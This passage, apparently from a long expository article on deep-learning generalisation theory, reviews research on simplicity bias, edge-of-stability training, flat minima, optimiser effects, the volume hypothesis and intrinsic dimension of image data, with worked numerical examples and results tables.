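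According to Simon and colleagues, Saxe and colleagues showed that deep linear networks learn their patterns in this way, strongest first, given suitable inputs and starting weights. Smaller starting weights strengthen the effect, and Arora and colleagues found that greater depth does too. The effect can determine the final solution as well as the order in which the network learns patterns. In the table with 1, 2 and 3, a single pattern can fit all the known entries, which leaves no error to make a second pattern grow.

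Nonlinear networks learn in a similar order. Arpit and colleagues found in 2017 that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise exceptions. Rahaman and colleagues found in 2019 that they learn low frequencies first, so a network fitting a slow wave with a fast ripple on top learns the wave before the ripple. But learning simple patterns first does not guarantee that the final function is simple. The largest network in the study by Kubo, Uda and Iida went on to learn the wrong labels too.

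### Lazy and feature-learning training

Networks can fit their data in two different ways, depending on the scale of their outputs and starting weights. Simon and colleagues illustrated this by repeating an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, its hidden weights grew and lined up with the three directions that mattered. When they multiplied it by 30, the hidden weights barely moved, although the loss still fell. Researchers call the first kind of training rich, or feature-learning, and the second lazy.

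In lazy training, tiny changes to many weights add up to a large change in the output. Because each change is tiny, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, so the theory of linear regression applies. The regression's features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight at the start of training. The dot product of two inputs' features is a fixed measure of their similarity, called the neural tangent kernel. With squared error, gradient descent reaches the fit that changes the weights least. This description becomes exact for infinitely wide networks with a standard scaling of the weights.

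A small change to the linear model shows that the starting scale can affect which fit gradient descent finds. Each weight is written as a difference of two squares, *w* = *u*² − *v*², and training starts with *u* = *v*, so that *w* is zero whatever the size of *u*. Vardi reports that very large starting values of *u* and *v* lead to the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and very small ones to the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. For *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, the large start gives (1, 2) again, while the small start gives (0, 2.5). The second fit ignores the first feature, which helps if only a few features affect the answer.

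*Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods* (Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar, 2025) compares the two kinds of training on the XOR problem, where each input has *d* coordinates but the label depends only on whether two of them agree. Known guarantees for lazy training require about *d*² examples. The paper proves that a small network with squaring units, trained with very large steps, needs only about *d*. For *d* = 1,000, that is roughly a thousand examples instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The large steps let the hidden weights move far enough to pick out the relevant coordinates.

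Results for the lazy limit therefore miss much of what real networks do. They treat the features as fixed and often predict that a network needs far more data than it does. They still have uses. For example, Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is close to the lazy limit.

### Large steps and the edge of stability

The results so far mostly assume small steps, but engineers often train with large ones. A popular idea is that large steps and the noise in SGD lead to flat minima, and that flat minima generalise better. Researchers usually measure sharpness by the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives). Rounding the weights to fewer digits at a flat minimum reduces accuracy only slightly, which links flatness to the compression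 bounds in the previous section.

Step size limits how sharp a minimum gradient descent can settle at. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½λ*w*², where *w* is the displacement from the minimum and λ is the curvature. A step of size η multiplies *w* by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 15, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the minimum but lands closer to it. With λ = 25, the factor is −1.5, so each step lands further away. Gradient descent therefore can't settle at a minimum whose curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

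Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when they trained networks on the full dataset at every step, sharpness usually rose to about this limit, 2/η, and stayed there. The loss still fell, though unevenly. They called this regime the edge of stability. Simon and colleagues describe an explanation by Damian and colleagues, in which the shape of the loss pushes the weights towards places where the valley is less steep as they swing back and forth across it. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues closely predicted the training paths of realistic networks by adding a penalty for curvature to a smooth version of gradient descent.

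Wang and Roberts (2025), in *Training Instabilities Induce Flatness Bias in Gradient Descent*, argue that the unstable periods themselves improve generalisation. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 without any randomness in the choice of examples, and measured accuracy on images held back from training:

| Step size | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, original images | 67.1% | 70.5% | 72.7% | 73.6% |
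| VGG19, with cropped and flipped copies | 78.1% | 81.7% | 84.0% | 84.1% |
| ResNet20, with cropped and flipped copies | 83.7% | 86.1% | 87.0% | 87.3% |

In a separate set of smaller networks, accuracy barely changed with step size below the stability limit and rose sharply above it. Networks that spent longer at a large step size before switching to a small one reached flatter, more accurate solutions. Larger steps stop helping at some point, since ResNet20 diverged at a step size of 6.4.

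They propose that the steepest directions rotate during an unstable period until the weights happen to reach a flatter region, where training becomes stable again. They model the logarithm of a curvature measure as a random walk whose jumps are larger at higher levels. If each jump is a tenth of the current level, a rise and then a fall takes the level from 10 to 11 to 9.9, and a fall and then a rise takes it from 10 to 9 to 9.9. The typical level therefore drifts down, even though rises and falls are equally likely. The work appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2026, and the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions* presents the proposal as a concrete mechanism behind good generalisation. The accuracy results are convincing evidence that large steps help in these networks, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason, because step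 size also changes other properties of the solution.

### Does flatness explain generalisation?

Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that networks computing the same function can differ in sharpness. In the earlier two-weight chain, trained to turn 1 into 2, the sharpness at any exact fit is *w*₁² + *w*₂². The pair (1.41, 1.41) has a sharpness of about 4, and (0.1, 20) has a sharpness of about 400. Both double every input, so they have the same test error on any data. The same can be done in networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Multiplying one layer by a positive constant and dividing the next by it can make the minimum as sharp as one likes without changing the function.

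This rules out a general law that sharp minima generalise badly, but it leaves open whether flatter minima tend to do better among those that training reaches. Researchers have tried measures of sharpness that do not change under rescaling, but Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, cite studies in which even these measures correlated little with test accuracy, or in which sharper minima did better. Wang and Roberts themselves warned in an earlier version of their work, *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024), that sharpness can be an unreliable guide.

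Matveev and colleagues also tested whether flatness and small norm work together. They trained networks with many step sizes, mostly on 5,000 images. As the step size increased, the norm and sharpness of the final solution hardly changed until a critical value, above which sharpness fell and the norm rose. The network with the lowest test error never had the smallest norm, and in some settings it was trained with an intermediate step size. They proved for a very simple network that neither the flattest fit nor the smallest-norm fit need be the best.

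Linear regression is another difficulty for the flatness account. Zhang and colleagues point out that every exact fit of a linear model has the same curvature, so flatness cannot be used to distinguish the solution (1, 2) from (5, 0).

Noise in SGD leads to flat minima only under certain conditions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, start from earlier results that SGD behaves as if it added a small penalty on the size of each batch's gradient. If the labels are noisy, the gradients of individual examples still move the weights after the average error has reached its minimum. In the two-weight chain, the squared size of these gradients is proportional to *w*₁² + *w*₂², so the penalty makes the weights drift towards the flattest fit.

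With several outputs, SGD can favour a sharper fit over a flatter one. Suppose one hidden unit feeds two outputs, the first of which should multiply the input by 2 and has exact labels, while the second should multiply it by 0.1 and has noisy labels. If the square of the input averages 1, the random pushes that the noisy labels give the weights are smallest at a fit with a total curvature of about 40, although another fit has a total curvature of 5.7. Xu and colleagues proved for deep linear networks that SGD favours the flattest fit when all outputs are equally noisy and their noise is unrelated, and that uneven noise can make it favour arbitrarily sharp fits. Their experiments with nonlinear networks, including transformers, showed the same trend.

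In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (November 2025) trained some networks on a small part of a dataset and others on more of it, then measured the size of each network's minimum using only the loss on the small part. They moved the weights in 500 random directions and recorded how far the weights could move before the loss passed a threshold. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on little data had the largest and flattest minima, and generalised worst. The networks trained on more data also fitted the small part, but at sharper minima.

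A network that fits 60,000 digits has to satisfy many more constraints than one that fits 600, so its weights can vary less without spoiling the fit. When Fan and colleagues varied the batch size instead of the amount of data, larger minima did correspond to better accuracy. Flatness therefore seems useful for comparing networks trained on the same data, but it can't explain why more data helps. It also doesn't settle whether large minima are common simply because they fill more of the weight space, which the next section discusses.

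*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* shows that, for networks with one hidden layer, flatness provides weaker guarantees as the input dimension increases.

### Does the choice of optimiser matter?

An optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a common alternative to SGD, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix and makes the update about equally strong in all directions of that matrix.

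The first example in this section shows that the optimiser can change the solution. For *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, the slope for *w*₂ is always twice the slope for *w*₁. Adam's division cancels this difference, so both weights move by the same amount and end at about (1.67, 1.67) instead of (1, 2). For a new input of (1, 0), Adam's solution predicts 1.67 and gradient descent's predicts 1. Which prediction is better depends on where the data come from. Soudry and colleagues note that Adam also changes gradient descent's bias towards a maximum margin.

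Simon and colleagues say that Adam and Muon consistently outperform SGD for training large language models, and that nobody knows why. This is not yet evidence that Adam and Muon lead to better generalisation, because these models see most of their text only once, so an optimiser that lowers the training loss faster will also lower the test loss. Testing for a difference in generalisation would require comparing models with equal training loss.

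When networks see the same images many times, the optimiser's behaviour seems to affect generalisation. Wang and Roberts modified Adam to restore the instabilities that occur with large steps, and the modified version generalised better. Such effects are moderate. In their table, going from the smallest step size to the largest added 3.6 to 6.5 percentage points of accuracy, while adding cropped and flipped images at the largest step size added 10.5 points for VGG19. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the gap between a fully connected network and a small Inception network was about 33 points.

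### The learning mechanics programme

Each of these results covers a special case and has its own assumptions. Simon and colleagues argued in April 2026 that the results are the beginnings of a single theory, which they call learning mechanics. Like mechanics in physics, it would describe motion, here the movement of weights during training, and would predict averages over many weights without following each one. They cite as evidence solvable models such as deep linear networks, limits such as infinite width, and regularities such as the edge of stability.

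This research has already made it easier to choose the step size for large transformers. In one standard setup, the best step size falls as the network gets wider, so engineers have to search for it again at each size. Theory led to a different scaling that keeps the best step size nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it for a large one.

Simon and colleagues list ten open problems, several of them about generalisation, that they expect a theory to solve within a decade. Nobody has identified a measure of complexity that deep networks minimise in general, or explained why lower curvature sometimes improves generalisation. There is also no general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs, and no adequate theory of the structure in natural data. So far the programme has been better at predicting how training proceeds than at explaining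 why trained networks work on new examples.

Many theorists suspect that real networks approximate ideal ones with infinite width and infinitely small training steps, and that the differences usually make performance worse. The accuracy gains from large steps seem to count against this working assumption. Simon and colleagues would give it up only if such gains were general and could not be achieved any other way. Training with small steps and a curvature penalty might provide the same benefit.

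## How the architecture favours simple functions

A neural network has an inductive bias even before training. With random weights, it is far more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complicated one. This suggests the volume hypothesis, that weight settings which generalise well take up most of the space of settings that fit the training data. If so, almost any method of fitting the data would produce a network that generalises well, and gradient descent would contribute less than people usually think. Researchers test this with guess-and-check, which draws random weights until a draw fits the training data.

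### The map from weights to functions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied the parameter-function map, which gives the function a network computes for each setting of its weights.

For a single unit, we can write out the whole map. Suppose the unit has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are each 0 or 1. It outputs "yes" if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above zero and "no" otherwise, and each of the three numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* can be −1, 0 or 1. That makes 27 weight settings for 16 possible functions:

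| Function | Weight settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always "no" | 12 |
| Always "yes" | 4 |
| Each of 11 others, such as "both inputs are 1" | 1 |
| Each of the remaining 3, such as "exactly one input is 1" | 0 |

The simplest functions can be produced by the most weight settings because they leave more of the weights free to vary. For example, when *b* is −1, the other two weights make no difference unless both are 1.

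Now suppose the three training examples (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) are all labelled "no". Thirteen weight settings fit them. Twelve always give "no", and one gives "yes" when both inputs are 1. Guess-and-check therefore predicts "no" for the unseen input (1, 1) with probability 12/13, although the two functions fit the data equally well. This preference helps if the correct answer is "no" and harms if it is "yes", as expected from the no-free-lunch theorem.

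### How strong the bias is

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the bias in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Those inputs have 128 possible combinations, and a function gives a yes-or-no answer for each, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. The network can produce almost all of them. The researchers drew up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

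Across the ten billion draws, the counts followed Zipf's law, in which a function's probability is inversely proportional to its rank. The most common function had a probability of about 1.1%, and the hundredth most common about 0.011%. With equal probabilities, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. If Zipf's law holds for all the functions, the probabilities of the most and least likely differ by about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, because ten billion draws are only enough to measure the most common functions.

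The common functions were also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a Lempel-Ziv method, which is related to the methods that compress computer files and gives a low score to strings with many repeated patterns. All the high-probability functions had low scores. This agrees with a general bound from algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of shortest descriptions:

*P*(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

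Here *P*(*f*) is the probability that random weights produce the function *f*, *K*(*f*) is its complexity in bits, and *a* and *b* are constants that don't depend on *f*. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The bound holds because a probable function always has a short description. We could rank the functions by probability and identify each one by its position in the list. Probable functions come early, so their positions are small numbers that take few bits to write. This works if the map is simple to describe, as it is for a neural network. The bound implies that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple. It doesn't prove that a network is biased, since it also allows all functions to be equally unlikely.

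In a larger test, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights for a four-layer convolutional network (a type designed for images) and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Again, the more probable labellings were simpler.

### Weakening the bias

These results show that random networks favour simple functions, but some other property could still explain why trained networks perform well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested this by varying the strength of the preference for simple functions. They used ten-layer networks with tanh units, which squash their output to between −1 and 1. Large random starting weights make such a network chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This weakens its preference for simple functions.

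In one experiment, networks with small and large starting weights were trained on 64 of the 128 possible inputs until they got every answer right, then tested on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the networks with the weaker bias towards simple functions did much worse. When it was very complex, both kinds did poorly. A learner that chose at random among all the functions that fit the training data, with no preference for simple ones, did no better than chance.

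The chaotic network's weaker bias still made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This was not enough to favour simple functions overall, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8*K*), where *K* is the complexity in bits, functions with a complexity of 100 bits are, as a group, 65,536 times as likely as functions with a complexity of 20 bits, so a random fit will usually be far too complicated.

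Mingard and colleagues also set a limit on complexity and threw away any solution above it. As they raised the limit, the unbiased learner made steadily more errors. The strongly biased network's error rate hardly changed, because the network rarely learned the more complex functions. A network can represent so many functions that the classical bounds are uninformative, but this does little harm to generalisation if most of those functions are very unlikely.

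This experiment is hard to interpret because larger starting weights also change how gradient descent runs. But Mingard and colleagues could predict the main features of the results without modelling gradient descent, by multiplying the probability of each level of complexity in a random network by the chance that functions of that complexity fit the training data. The predictions matched the complexity of the functions that the trained networks learned, whether the bias was strong or weak. This is good evidence that the bias of the untrained network caused the difference, at least for small networks and yes-or-no inputs.

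A bias towards simplicity can also be too strong. Mingard (2025) argues in the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* that efficient learning requires probabilities close to Zipf's law, and that a steeper preference for simplicity makes a learner miss many of the functions it should be able to learn.

### Are neural networks roughly Bayesian?

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each function, called the prior, and removes every function that does not fit the data. The remaining functions keep their relative probabilities. Guess-and-check draws from exactly this distribution, as in the example with probabilities of 12/13 and 1/13. If SGD did the same, trained networks would generalise because of the prior, which depends on the architecture and on how the weights are drawn.

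Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two directly in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. For their main task, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection. They trained it a million times, starting from different random weights, and each time recorded its answers on 100 test images. Guess-and-check would have taken far too long, so they estimated its results with a Gaussian process, which exactly matches an infinitely wide random network.

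There are about 10³⁰ ways to label 100 images, yet the same few tens of labellings accounted for 90% of the results from both SGD and the Gaussian process. On average, SGD got 1.88% of the test images wrong and the Gaussian process got 1.61% wrong. The agreement was also good for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing and for a recurrent network (one that reads its input word by word) on film reviews, with Adam in place of plain SGD.

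Joar Skalse, who worked on that study, described this research as a candidate for a theory of generalisation in a blog post, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. A comment below the post makes the argument more explicit. Many weight settings reach the lowest possible loss, and someone who knew nothing about the optimiser might guess that it picks one in proportion to its probability at initialisation. SGD could have strongly favoured some solutions over others, but according to the comment, the guess is nearly right, so good generalisation must come mostly from the prior.

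Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the Gaussian process requires infinite width and so does not apply to practical networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) make the same objection in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. Earlier work by Valle Pérez and colleagues partly answers it. They found that a Gaussian process agreed very closely with random draws from a real network of ordinary width, though they could check this only for ten images at a time.

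Feature learning, described in the previous section, is a bigger problem. Mingard's thesis reports that optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, and that the approximation breaks down when networks learn features. "Kind of Bayesian" therefore seems a fair description of wide networks on fairly easy tasks, but it may not describe the networks people most want to understand.

### Why a random fit can generalise

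Randomly drawn weights can generalise if we keep only the draws that fit the training data, because a function that is often wrong is unlikely to fit many training examples.

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all weight settings produce the correct function. These settings fit any training set without wrong labels. Now consider a weight setting whose function gets at least a fraction *t* of new inputs wrong. It fits one random example with probability at most 1 − *t*, and *n* independent examples with probability at most (1 − *t*)^*n*. So, averaged over possible training sets, the settings that are this bad but still fit the data make up at most a fraction (1 − *t*)^*n* of the space. A random fit is therefore bad with probability at most

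(1 − *t*)^*n* / *p*

If one weight setting in a million is correct and there are 1,000 training examples, the probability that a random fit has an error of 2% or more is at most about 0.2%. With only 500 examples, the formula gives 41, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The number of weights affects the bound only through *p*. The countable-hypothesis bound involves the same tradeoff, but uses file size instead of volume.

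Valle Pérez and colleagues used a related bound that replaces *p* with the probability that random weights fit the training labels. They estimated this probability with a Gaussian process for 10,000 images divided into two classes. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the bound was 13.4% and the actual error was 2.3%. On CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5%, barely better than guessing, and the actual error was 32.0%.

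Putting the MNIST figure back into the formula implies that random weights fit the 10,000 labels with a probability of around 10⁻⁶²⁰. This is too small for anyone to find such a fit by guessing, but it is far larger than the probability of matching the labels by tossing a coin for each image, which is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰. The bound is informative because of this difference.

### A theorem about random fits in large networks

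The argument above works only if the correct function fills a large enough part of the weight space. This is not obvious in a large network, because a function that required millions of weights to have particular values would occupy almost no volume. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) proves that if a small ReLU network can explain the data, most weights of a larger one need not be fixed.

Suppose the small network has width *w* (the number of units per layer) and depth *d* (the number of layers), and the large one has width *W* and depth *D*. We can build a copy of the small network inside the large one:

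1. In each layer of the large network, reserve *w* units for the copy. If the large network has layers to spare, the extra ones pass the signal along.
2. Give every other unit a strongly negative bias, so that it always outputs zero.
3. Keep the weights between reserved units close to their values in the small network. There are about *w*² of these per layer.
4. Keep the weights from reserved units to switched-off units small, so that those units stay off. There are about *w*(*W* − *w*) of these per layer.
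5. Let all the other weights take any value in the allowed range. They come from units that output zero, so they have no effect.

The construction restricts only about *wW* of the *W*² weights in each layer, or *wWD* in the whole network. All the weight settings it allows compute nearly the same function and together fill a large volume. Madhow and Wang call them deep lifts of the small network. A trained network need not have this structure. The construction only shows that enough good solutions exist to outweigh the bad ones.

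The proof needs an extra factor of *d* because the effects of small changes to the weights can grow from layer to layer. By the theorem, a random fit then has, with high probability, an error of at most order *wdWD*/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples. For *w* = 10, *d* = 3, *W* = 1,000 and *D* = 10, the numerator is 300,000. The large network has about 9 million weights, so a bound based on counting every weight would require about 30 times as many examples, ignoring constants and logarithms in both bounds. Doubling the width of the large network doubles the theorem's numerator but roughly quadruples the number of weights.

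But the ignored factors are large. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, weights no bigger than 1, and an output tolerance of 0.01, the logarithmic term raises the factor of 3 to about 72. The bound would then be informative only with more than 7 million examples, even before multiplying by another constant. The theorem describes how error grows with the size of the networks, but it would not guarantee the accuracy of a real network.

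Buzaglo and colleagues had proved a similar result in 2024 for weights limited to a discrete set of values. With continuous weights, exact copies of the small network have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that slightly inexact copies also work. Their guarantee also allows for wrong labels, but if a fixed fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error bound levels off at order *W*ε, where *W* is the width. For a width of 1,000, the bound is uninformative unless fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

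### Width and depth can have opposite effects

Guess-and-check does not always work. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, in which a learner fills in a table by multiplying matrices. They proved that guess-and-check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it is no better than ignoring the data. But it improves as the number of matrices in the product grows, and approaches a perfect result.

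The table from the previous section, with known entries 1, 2 and 3 and one missing entry, shows why width is harmful. If the table is the product of a single column and a single row, the missing entry must be 6. In a wider factorisation, each entry is a sum of many random products. As the number of products grows, the entries behave increasingly like independent draws from a bell curve, by the central limit theorem. The three known entries then carry no information about the fourth. Guess-and-check accepts a table when the known entries are right, but the missing entry is still random.

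Depth favours simple functions because multiplying many random matrices makes one pattern dominate. If each layer strengthened one pattern 1.5 times as much as another, the first would be about 58 times as strong after ten layers. When a deep factorisation is used to fill in a table with missing entries, the tables it produces are therefore almost always close to rank one. If the true table also has rank one, the known entries are enough to find the missing ones.

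Alexander and colleagues confirmed both effects in experiments on 5 × 5 tables of rank one, using 15 measurements. Gradient descent generalised well at all widths and depths, although less well with one type of nonlinear unit. The width theorem, together with earlier proofs that gradient descent succeeds on this problem, gives the first proven case in which guess-and-check is worse than gradient descent.

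The theorems hold only under narrow conditions. The width result covers linear units and units such as tanh, whose output changes sign when the input does, but not ReLU units. It also assumes that how closely a draw must fit the data is fixed in advance, so guess-and-check might still work if wider networks had to fit more closely. The depth result requires linear units, a true table of rank one, and random weights scaled in a particular way. The width result is consistent with Madhow and Wang, whose error bound also grows with width and so becomes uninformative if the network widens while the data stay the same.

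### Experiments that replace gradient descent with guessing

Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis under that name in 2023. They trained small image networks by guess-and-check and by SGD. Among networks with the same training loss, after a correction for the size of the weights, the two methods gave similar test errors. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason for generalisation and that the bias of SGD is secondary.

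Such experiments have to be tiny. Tossing a coin for each image gets all of 16 yes-or-no labels right about once in 65,000 attempts, and all of 32 about once in 4 billion. Random networks can do better or worse than coin tosses, but the number of attempts needed still rises very quickly as labels are added.

Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and found a flaw. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. With such large weights, a network has a very low loss as soon as it gets every example right, and the gradients become so small that training practically stops while some examples are still very close to the boundary between the classes. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess-and-check, because multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive constant leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

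Peleg and Hein used each method to find 2,000 networks that fitted 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, SGD got 83.6% of the test images right and guess-and-check got 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess-and-check stayed about the same and so made more than four times as many errors as SGD.

This refutes the claim that the two methods are equally good, but it also shows that the architecture contributes a lot. With only 16 training examples and no gradient descent, random fits classified about 83% of the test images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

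Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks generalised better when trained by SGD, but width hardly affected random fits, so Peleg and Hein attribute its benefit to SGD. Deeper networks generalised worse by similar amounts with both methods, which suggests that the architecture is responsible, although they do not claim that depth is always harmful. Their training sets had at most 32 examples.

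### Counting solutions with larger training sets

Other researchers estimate how much of the weight space corresponds to each level of accuracy. Physicists use similar methods to estimate how many arrangements of atoms have a given energy, a quantity they call the density of states. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied this approach to a small network that had to separate points arranged in spirals. A typical weight setting that fitted the training data had very high test accuracy, and deeper networks did better.

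Yang and colleagues reported similar results in 2026 for a range of tasks with larger training sets. According to Pakman and colleagues, the typical solution with low training loss often did as well as or better than highly optimised SGD. In one example, this advantage disappeared when the network was wide enough.

These results seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. They used three small convolutional networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. The images came from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), which each have ten classes.

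They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, a random walk through the weight settings that flips a few weights at a time. Suppose that, of the networks that fit the training data, 1,000 times as many have 66% test accuracy as have 70%. An ordinary random walk would spend nearly all its time at 66%. The Wang-Landau algorithm keeps an estimate of the number of networks at each accuracy and raises it with every visit. If a proposed move leads from an accuracy with estimate *g* to one with a higher estimate *g*′, the algorithm accepts it only with probability *g*/*g*′. The walk gradually avoids the common accuracies, and the visits even out once the estimate for 66% is 1,000 times the estimate for 70%. The algorithm then repeats the process with smaller increases until the estimates settle. The longest run took 645 hours.

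Guess-and-check would almost certainly produce the accuracy with the highest estimate. Pakman and colleagues compared that accuracy with the one reached by gradient descent. Their training method adjusts continuous weights in the background and rounds them to +1 or −1. These are the results for the simplest of the three networks, with gradients from the full training set. The error ratios are calculated here from the accuracies in their table.

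| Data | Examples | Random fits | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Errors of random fits ÷ errors of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

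Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows, which would reconcile the earlier experiments. The gap between gradient descent and random fits, measured in percentage points, shrank from 30 to 600 examples for all three networks on both datasets. But this gap has to shrink eventually if both methods approach 100%, so it can't show on its own that random fits are catching up.

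Comparing the ratio of errors leads to a different conclusion on MNIST. Random fits made about 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, and about 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two networks. On Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three, but gradient descent got no better between 300 and 600 examples for two of them, which explains part of the fall. When Pakman and colleagues trained with small batches instead of the full training set, the ratio fell for one network on MNIST and rose slightly for the other two, though some of these accuracies varied by eight percentage points or more between runs.

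One can also compare the methods by how much data each needs. On both datasets, random fits with 600 examples did worse than gradient descent with 300. The evidence that gradient descent's advantage shrinks is therefore reasonable for Fashion-MNIST, but for MNIST it depends on how one measures the advantage.

A clearer result is that random fits became more alike as the training set grew. With 30 examples, solutions with quite different test accuracies all fitted the data. With 600, almost all of the volume of solutions lay in a narrower range around the most common accuracy. This helps to explain why Fan and colleagues found that networks trained on little data end up in the largest minima and generalise worst. A few examples rule out so little of the weight space that poor solutions can fill most of what remains.

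The effects of width and depth differ between studies. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, the wider network improved random fits in five of six comparisons, by at most 2.4 points, while Peleg and Hein found that width had hardly any effect. Depth had mixed effects in Pakman and colleagues' experiments, was harmful in Peleg and Hein's networks, and was beneficial in Alexander and colleagues' theorem. No general rule about network shape seems to cover all these cases.

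Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a separate explanation. The share of the volume that good solutions fill can vary widely between problems, whereas the bias towards simple functions does not depend on the problem.

These experiments also differ greatly from ordinary practice, where most networks have continuous weights and many have thousands of times more weights. Even the full MNIST training set has 60,000 images, a hundred times as many as the largest set in these experiments, and nobody has measured whether random fits would match gradient descent at that size.

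## How structure in the data makes learning possible

The networks' bias towards simple functions explains good generalisation only if real data suit it. Images and text have several kinds of structure that reduce the number of examples a learner needs, and researchers have measured some of these structures.

### The curse of dimensionality

A learner that assumes only that nearby inputs usually have similar answers needs an example close to every input it might be given. If we divide each side of a cube into ten, there are 1,000 cells to cover. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so dividing each pixel's range into ten gives 10⁷⁸⁴ cells, and MNIST has only 60,000 training images.

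In high dimensions, collecting more data does little to bring examples closer together. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, point out that with *P* examples in *d* dimensions, the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only as *P*^(−1/*d*). Halving that distance takes 8 times as many examples in three dimensions and about 10²³⁶ times as many in 784. They conclude that any task a network can learn from a realistic amount of data must be highly structured.

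### Low intrinsic dimension

Real images can vary in fewer ways than they have pixels. When a cup turns on a table, thousands of pixels change, but one number, the angle, describes the change. The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of variables needed to describe it.

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates the intrinsic dimension of image datasets from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a flat sheet, a circle with twice the radius contains four times as many points, so the 20th nearest neighbour is typically about 4.5 times as far away as the nearest. In 40 dimensions, it is only about 8% further away. The estimates depend on how many neighbours are used, so the table gives the range for 3 to 20 neighbours.

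| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7–13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13–26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26–43 |

Nobody knows the true dimension of a set of photographs, so Pope and colleagues checked the method on pictures of dogs that a network generated from 128 input numbers. When they let only ten of those numbers vary, the estimates were close to ten.

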